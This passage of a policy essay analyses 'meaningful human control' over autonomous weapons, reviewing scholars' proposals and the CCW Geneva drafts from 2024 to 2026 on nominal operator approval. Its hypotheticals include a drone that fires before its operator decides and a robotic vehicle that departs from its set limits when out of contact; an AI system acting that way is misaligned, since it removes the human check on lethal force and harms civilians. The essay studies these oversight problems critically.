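Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, makes a related argument for West Point's Modern War Institute. She imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It sends its operators a request to strike. An operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control. A campaign planner had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas, and developers had set the limits of its behaviour.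 She wants to examine human control during design, operational planning and the engagement itself.

Trabucco is right that the operator decided nothing, since the drone fired without waiting for an answer. But the planner could not have known who would be near the vehicle. She also points out that designers can sway an operator by displaying a 95% chance that the target is an enemy instead of a 5% chance that it isn't. This is a good reason to look at every stage. However, she doesn't claim that the stages together amount to meaningful control, so an army can't use her account to decide when it may safely drop the final approval.

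### Weapons that nobody supervises

Wood argues that military systems can act as extensions of their users' will, and he defends weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, meaningful control requires humans only in the policy loop.

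Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander can also limit its range, set it to switch off after an hour, or require matching readings from several kinds of sensor before it fires. Each limit rules out some unwanted strikes. Wood says that if the commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and the weapon does so, each strike carries out the commander's will.

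He is more worried about decision-support software, because people who defer to it become "meat-robots pressing buttons". On this view, an officer who approves a name after twenty seconds may have less control than a commander who carefully sets up a weapon and then can't intervene, so having a human in the loop is not safer by definition.

Wood assumes that armies act in good faith and that users are competent. He defends the first assumption by pointing out that no rule matters to people who mean to ignore it. But approvals usually become nominal without any bad faith, through haste, habit or workload, and the choice of a weapon's settings can become nominal in the same way. A tired commander may reuse yesterday's grid square or accept the one that planning software suggests. Wood writes that users of autonomous weapons must consider the full context in advance, but they may fail to do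 so, just as operators may approve a target without reading the file.

His idea of control is also very broad. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but is using it criminally. If so, requiring meaningful control would not rule out a reckless launch, and other laws of war would have to prohibit it.

### From control to command

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and two colleagues, all based in Australia, propose giving the machine orders in place of supervision. They argue that constant supervision wastes a machine's speed and fails when an enemy jams the communications link. They take the term in their title from Devitt's 2023 paper on giving weapons their orders in advance, which drew on the care directives that patients leave for doctors. Their own model is mission command, a military practice with Prussian origins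 in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to do the job.

They illustrate this with a casualty evacuation. A commander tells a robotic vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital by a partly hidden route, and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle can't get its message through, so it goes ahead without waiting. The commander hears about the detour when it is already under way, and approves it.

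That behaviour is sensible for an ambulance but would be alarming in a weapon, because the limit stopped applying just when the commander was out of reach, and later approval can't undo a strike. An army could avoid this by programming weapons to hold fire whenever they reach a limit and can't get an answer, though the weapons would then lose some of the independence the researchers want. Hepworth and colleagues concede that the mutual trust that mission command depends on doesn't carry over to machines. Unlike a machine, a human subordinate who departs from orders also has legal duties.

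### Roff's later reading of meaningful control

Wood cites Heather Roff, who had worked with Moyes on the concept of meaningful human control, in support of the policy loop. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, written a week after a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, Roff says the concept was always about "processes and rules" that humans create and govern, not direct physical control of a weapon. She rejects the idea that a human must pull the trigger for every shot or push a button for every engagement.

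Yet in 2013, Article 36 wrote that initiating an attack "should require a positive action by a human operator". Trabucco takes this to mean that a weapon may not engage a target by itself, and objects that such a rule defeats the purpose of autonomy. Her reading is too strict, because the 2013 paper accepts that one attack may include several targets. A commander who fires a salvo of sensor-fused shells at a group of vehicles has taken a positive action without approving each vehicle. Roff and Article 36 therefore agree that a person does not have to trigger every shot.

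The 2016 and 2024 accounts differ more on what a weapon may do after its first attack. In 2016, Roff and Moyes held that a weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a human orders it to. In 2024, Roff imagined an autonomous aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses threats, chooses and fires a missile, and flies home. She thought this could be completely permissible under meaningful human control. The 2016 paper might also allow this if the flight is a single attack. But if the aircraft destroyed a radar at noon and a convoy 50 kilometres away at two o'clock, the 2016 paper would almost certainly require a second human order, whereas "processes and rules" in the 2024 account could mean only the instructions given before take-off.

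Roff could keep both positions, since requiring a fresh order before each attack is itself a rule. In her 2024 article, she still treats the attack as the right unit of analysis but doesn't repeat that requirement. She also says that meaningful human control and the American "appropriate human judgment" are essentially the same. That claim is more plausible without the requirement for a fresh order, because the Pentagon's policy has no such requirement.

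Wood complains that requiring control over individual attacks is a "ban in disguise" that would outlaw missile defences, because every strike might count as an individual attack. The 2013 wording also weakens this complaint, since Article 36 never counted attacks that way. Its requirement does exclude weapons that go from one attack to the next on their own, but Article 36 said so openly, in a paper that called for a treaty to prohibit them.

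### How earlier control can become nominal

Campaigners can answer all these proposals by pointing out that people rubber-stamp documents as well as targets, so moving control to an earlier stage would only move the problem again.

| Proposal | Where humans exercise control | How it could become nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings | Certifying the target and the weapon | An official signs a test report without checking whether the tests resemble the war |
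| Ekelhof | Decisions throughout the targeting process | Each office assumes that another has checked |
| Trabucco | Design, planning and engagement | A planner authorises whatever the designers made possible |
| Wood | Setting the area, time and target profile | The commander reuses old settings |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Stating the purpose and limits | The commander approves a departure that has already happened |

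Early control has some advantages over last-minute approval. Testers usually have months instead of the twenty seconds an officer has at a screen, and outsiders can repeat the tests but not the officer's decision. Cummings also proposes ending the legal protection that American manufacturers have when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield, which would give them a reason to test properly. But outsiders can repeat only the tests they know about, and Article 36 noted in 2013 that Britain did not publish its reviews of new weapons.

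Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposed a form of early control in which national weapon reviews would check whether a system allows enough human control. Reviewers would ask which civilian objects fit the target profile, whether a commander can limit the area and time enough to assess particular strikes, and what the weapon can report back after launch. Article 36 insisted that reviews were not enough without a legal duty of human control. Without that duty, a reviewer could find that a weapon gives its commander almost no control and still have no clear ground for rejecting it.

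Even an honest and careful certifier can't judge circumstances that don't exist yet, which is the harder problem for early control. The ICRC told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of a weapon at every stage, but does require control over the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". Unlike a test report, a commander's decision shortly before launch can sometimes provide that control.

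### Eight missiles at sea

Suppose a warship far from land detects eight missiles 18 kilometres away, skimming the waves at 600 metres per second. They will arrive in 30 seconds. If an officer spends five seconds approving each interception, the last approval will come ten seconds too late. At two seconds each, the officer finishes in time but learns almost nothing. According to Cummings, people need about half a second just to see a problem and react, which is a quarter of the time spent on each approval. Dropping the approvals loses no real control and may save the crew.

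Earlier decisions can replace final approval because the relevant facts are unlikely to change in those 30 seconds. The captain can restrict the system to objects that approach the ship below 50 metres at more than 250 metres per second. No airliner flies like that on a normal route, and helicopters are too slow. A friendly jet might fit the profile, so the crew must keep such aircraft away or switch the system off. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons in a similar way, against missiles, radars or warships, mostly where no civilians are present and with a supervisor who can intervene. Switching the system on can count as the positive action that Article 36 calls for if the crew understand what will trigger the system.

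But that decision can go out of date. Suppose an overnight software update lowers the minimum target speed to 40 metres per second so that the ship can also stop slow drones. The captain switched the system on three days ago and doesn't hear about the update. A rescue helicopter now fits the target profile. The original tests were honest and the captain's decision was careful, but neither covers the new setting. Article 36 wanted changes to a system's sensors or software to trigger another review. The captain should also have to decide again whether to leave the system on. Asking for approval 30 seconds before impact would be a poor substitute for either the review or the new decision.

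### Thirty people in a city

Suppose an army sends armed drones over a city for 48 hours to find 30 enemy commanders and fire on any whose face they recognise. Assume in the army's favour that its lawyers have vetted every name and that the drones never misidentify anyone.

By the time the drones find them, one of the 30 is wounded in a hospital, another is surrendering, and a third is at a wedding. The law forbids attacking the first two, and a strike on the wedding would probably be disproportionate. Nobody could have put these facts in the file before launch, because they weren't yet true. The target in Ekelhof's example was a compound, which cannot surrender or move among civilians. The ICRC is particularly concerned about autonomous attacks on people because their legal protection can change quickly before a strike. Both the ICRC and Article 36 want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons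 that target people.

Limits like Wood's would prevent some of the harm. The army could let the drones fire only outdoors, between two and four in the morning, and when nobody else is within 30 metres of the target. That would spare the wedding guests, but specifying every way a person might surrender is much harder. Cummings suggests that a future weapon might detect a child in the last seconds of an attack and steer away, which operators of today's missiles can't do. This safeguard would be worth having under any system of approval, but it would leave open whether killing this commander tonight justifies the danger to the family next door.

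Wood might well oppose this search, since he accepts that other legal and moral principles can rule out a weapon that is under control. His disagreement with Article 36 would still matter for a treaty. A commander who understood the drones and launched them despite the risks could have meaningful control in Wood's sense, but not under Article 36's standard, because the drones would carry out several attacks without a fresh human judgement.

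Adding an operator who has only a still picture and ten seconds to decide would not solve the problem. But the army has much more time than the warship, since thirty decisions in 48 hours is one every 96 minutes on average. The drones could find and follow each person while an officer with live video and the right to refuse decides whether to attack. Some opportunities would come at the same moment, and others would pass while the officer was thinking. If the enemy jammed the link, the drones would have to hold fire and the army might lose its target, whereas a warship that waited for permission could lose its crew.

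## Nominal human input in the Geneva treaty talks

For about a month in 2024, the draft text at the Geneva talks treated a weapon with a rubber-stamping operator as an autonomous weapon. Five years earlier, several governments had refused to accept the words "human control" in an agreed text. The guiding principles that the GGE settled on that year refer instead to "human-machine interaction", which includes an operator pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

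In 2023 the CCW's members gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. At the first session, in 2024, the GCSP asked states to spell out what human control required, because some might otherwise resort to "nominal human control". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then began circulating a "rolling text", a draft he revised as governments commented on it.

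### The clause of July 2024

Article 36 reproduced the rolling text of 26 July 2024 with its own comments. The draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage a target without further intervention by a human operator". The description also covered weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation" and thus operate without "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement".

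The extension mattered because another sentence in the draft prohibited autonomous weapons that operate "without appropriate control or human judgement". Together, the two passages seem to ban a weapon whose operator approves every target by reflex. Article 36 welcomed the clause as a protection against loopholes and "bad-faith interpretations", and added that states should not permit any weapon, or any practice in the use of force, that lacks meaningful human control.

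The chair didn't define "nominal", so an army could have claimed that its operators' input was more than that. The word "thus" in the clause was also ambiguous. It could mean that every weapon with only nominal input lacks appropriate judgement, or it could limit the clause to weapons with nominal input that do lack it. On the first reading, the draft would have banned a ship's missile defence whose crew had set it up carefully but could only approve each interception without assessing it. The same system without the approval button would have escaped an automatic ban, since the crew could point to the judgement they exercised in setting it up. A rule that bans a weapon because of a button that adds no real control needs redrafting. The second reading avoids this result.

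### Four versions in a week

The group met from 26 to 30 August and discussed four versions of the description. In *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, an editorial for the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, Varella (2024) wrote that each was significantly weaker than the one before. By the fourth version, on Friday afternoon, the nominal-input clause was gone. Panama protested that most of the room had supported it, and that the chair could not "give preference to one very small group of states over the rest".

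Varella doesn't name the governments that objected to the clause. She reports that China, Russia, Türkiye and the United States considered the description of these weapons essential to progress, but not that any of them wanted this clause removed. The chair had consulted some delegations privately. Panama and Costa Rica complained that he had left them out, and the ICRC regretted that most delegations "did not get to see exactly how this sausage was made". So it is unclear whether the opponents thought the clause was badly drafted, thought it was unnecessary, or wanted to keep weapons that it would have covered.

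### What the December 2025 text required

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of a 2025 consultation asked whether the laws of war always require direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target. He also asked whether the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" acknowledged that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance beforehand. Article 36 disagrees with Wood and the other advocates of earlier control on the same issue.

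The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), leans towards indirect control. It describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can perform three tasks, identifying, selecting and engaging a target, "without intervention by a human operator". The nominal-input clause is absent, and so is the word "meaningful". States "should" ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control through measures that include:

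- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself;
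- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

A commander can set most of these limits before launch. They would have ruled out much of what worried Article 36 about a six-hour search over farmland. But none requires anyone to examine a particular target, and the human who assesses the legal obligations could make that assessment before anyone knows what the weapon will find.

The draft closes one old loophole. It still counts a weapon as autonomous if a human has set the parameters of its targets, so a government could not repeat Lord Astor's argument that setting up a naval gun keeps its operation under human control. But the draft reopens another loophole, in which someone approves the machine's choice without examining it.

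Under the text, states should also prevent and mitigate automation bias and provide understandable interfaces. Both recommendations are sensible for people who supervise autonomous weapons. But the people most exposed to automation bias are those who approve a machine's proposals, and a weapon that has to wait for their approval may fall outside the text's description of autonomous weapons. If so, neither recommendation applies to it.

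In September 2025 the chair's draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" without intervention, and delegations disagreed over whether to add "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The December draft includes it. Because the tasks are joined by "and", the draft covers only weapons that can do all three without intervention. The addition makes nominal human input more likely, because a manufacturer could now add a human at the identification stage and argue that the weapon isn't autonomous.

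### Whether control has to be human

The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and delegates spent much of it discussing the chair's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". The speeches are available in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record and may contain errors.

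Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, strongly recommended linking the word "human" to both "judgement" and "control". The statement gave no reason, but Pakistan's delegate did. He said that humans set the area, the duration and the target profile, and keep the ability to switch a weapon off. If "human" describes only the judgement, he said, a reader might conclude that "control is something that systems might apply". Norway, which called even the older phrase "a major concession", wanted people to be able to direct and limit the weapon in line with their judgements.

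Britain and Israel preferred the new order. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require, and that human judgement is the critical part. Israel's delegate said that the older phrase "strongly invites" people to read it as requiring continuous human control over a weapon in operation.

Britain is right that some controls are technical. An electronic boundary can keep a drone inside its search area more reliably than a tired operator can. But a person still has to choose the boundary, and someone may have to change it. Under the new wording, an officer could exercise judgement before launch and leave all control after launch to software, so nobody could intervene if they changed their mind. That may be good enough for a warship's missile defence, but not for drones that search a city for two days.

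Another part of the chair's proposal allowed humans to exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the use of the weapon will comply with the law. Pakistan warned that the determination could become "a substitute for the control". A state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no means of restraining the weapon. Two years after the clause disappeared, governments were still trying to exclude the same kind of approval. Nigeria asked for wording to make clear that indirect control did not permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement", and Bangladesh feared involvement that was "merely remote or procedural".

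Ireland proposed that humans keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that threats to an air defence system may arrive within seconds, too fast for a human to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the proposal wouldn't require constant control, only that a person be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. This is a good answer for a search that lasts hours, but in Singapore's case it leaves open whether the law requires a fresh judgement during those few seconds or whether the decision to switch the system on was enough.

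### The consensus report

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and Human Rights Watch reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said that the report includes a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict. By the chair's account, then, the report kept the new word order.

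*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the report's description of these weapons as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The part Sari quotes contains no general definition of "intervention" that specifies how much thought it involves.

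Human Rights Watch considered the report significantly watered down, though still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It said that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version lost:

- references to the design and development of the weapons;
- references to international law beyond IHL;
- the reference to ethical considerations;
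- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Some of these cuts matter for approvals because they concern what an operator sees on the screen and whether the system can explain its proposals. Russia and the United States had opposed the language on predictability and explainability since at least August 2024, when the United States argued that existing IHL did not require these qualities.

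The chair had already dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that can't be used lawfully. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

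Governments interpret even the agreed wording differently. According to a third United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Russia's delegate said the following week that states should decide for themselves what forms human control takes, which would also leave each army to decide whether its own operators' approvals are good enough.

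### Two more years of talks

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, was to make the next decision. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument, 70 of them CCW parties. That was a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but the convention works by consensus. The legal news site Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms and that Russia maintained existing law already covered the weapons.

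The conference therefore gave the group a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until they have finished drafting it. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and again asked for "meaningful human control". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, described the result as minimal.

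The delay has one advantage for critics of nominal approval, since negotiators could still restore a version of the 2024 clause. The September report is not a treaty, and its description of autonomous weapons is only a working one. However, any government that objected to the clause before could block it again.

### Four seconds to approve a van

Suppose that the armed drone circling the town now can't fire until an operator presses a button to approve the target. It classifies the van outside the bakery as a mortar carrier. The operator sees a still picture and the classification, and she approves each target in about four seconds. Whether this counts as "intervention by a human operator" depends on the draft.

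Under the July 2024 text, the drone is autonomous if the operator's input is nominal, and hers plainly is. To dispute this, her army would have to argue about what she knew and what she had time to consider. Those are the right questions to argue about, though the draft gave no test for settling them.

Under the December 2025 text, her army can much more easily argue that the drone is not an autonomous weapon. The drone doesn't fire unless she acts, and her act is an intervention in the ordinary sense of the word. Although the software identifies and selects targets without her, a weapon counts as autonomous only if it can identify, select and fire on them without intervention.

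The critic could argue instead that an act performed without any grounds for choosing isn't an intervention. This reading fits the purpose of the rule, but the negotiators' draft once had a sentence that covered this operator, and it was later deleted. Her army could take the deletion as evidence that a nominal press counts as intervention, while the critic could answer that the sentence only clarified what "intervention" already meant. Without a public explanation for the deletion, neither can prove their reading.

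The September 2026 report shifts attention from the operator to the machine. The chair said that what matters is what a system is "capable of doing", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. If the drone has an automatic mode, as Patriot does, it is capable of attacking without intervention even when its owner has switched that mode off, so adding a button would not take it outside the description. The earlier drafts suggested this by using the word "can", but the chair's statement makes it much clearer.

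An inspector can more easily check whether a drone has an automatic mode than what its operator was thinking, but the rule doesn't help if the manufacturer builds the drone without an automatic mode. The operator's four seconds then probably count as intervention, and the drone falls outside the description even if she does her job badly. It is also unclear how to classify a drone that would need only a software update to fire by itself.

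Classifying a weapon as autonomous also does not settle whether the human approval is adequate. An army could accept that its drone is covered and still claim that the same four-second press is the human judgement the report requires. Nigeria's proposed wording would have let critics answer that claim directly.

The chair's explanation suggests another way a weapon could fall outside the description. He distinguished a category of targets, within which the system chooses what to attack, from a "specific group of targets" that the personnel have "themselves determined", such as a particular formation. A weapon sent against a category is still autonomous, which implies that one sent against a specific group may not be. The distinction is reasonable and resembles Article 36's question about a weapon that chooses among vehicles in a group that a commander selected.

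But software might mark 14 scattered vehicles as a formation, and an officer might accept the grouping in four seconds. If that counts as determining the group, a single nominal approval could exempt the weapon for all 14 strikes. The word "themselves" suggests that it shouldn't count. Negotiators should say so in the text, because a future government may give less weight to what a chairman said on the final evening.

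### Software that only proposes targets

The drafts differ less on decision-support systems. The table compares the operator's drone with software that lists targets for a crewed aircraft, whose pilot must release the bomb.

| Text | Drone that can't fire without approval | Same drone with an automatic mode switched off | Software that lists targets for a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Autonomous if the approval is nominal | Autonomous | Not covered |
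| December 2025 | Probably not autonomous | Probably autonomous | Not covered |
| September 2026 | Probably not autonomous | Autonomous | Probably not covered |

Even the nominal-input clause would probably not have covered a system like Lavender. The clause applied to weapon systems, and the July draft expressly excluded autonomous systems that are not weapons. Restoring it would therefore cover the drone operator but not an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name before someone else carries out the strike.

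The September wording may be somewhat broader. Sari explains that under the earlier phrase, "functionally integrated", a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", could cover a looser network in which one computer finds a target, another checks it and a third directs the weapon. The chair said the meaning had not changed, but EJIL:Talk! gives good reasons to doubt this.

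If targeting software sends coordinates straight to a munition that flies there and explodes, the software could therefore be part of an autonomous weapon. An army could try to avoid that classification by having a clerk forward each set of coordinates after four seconds. If the network can't attack without the clerk, a government could say that a human intervenes, and the argument about the drone operator would recur at an earlier stage of targeting.

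Washington and Beijing have discussed a principle that covers more systems than the Geneva drafts but requires less of the people using them. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's version is broad enough to include software that only proposes targets, which the Geneva drafts mostly leave out. But an officer who approves every name on a list without opening a file is still involved in each decision, so the agreement he described would permit what the 2024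 clause was meant to catch.
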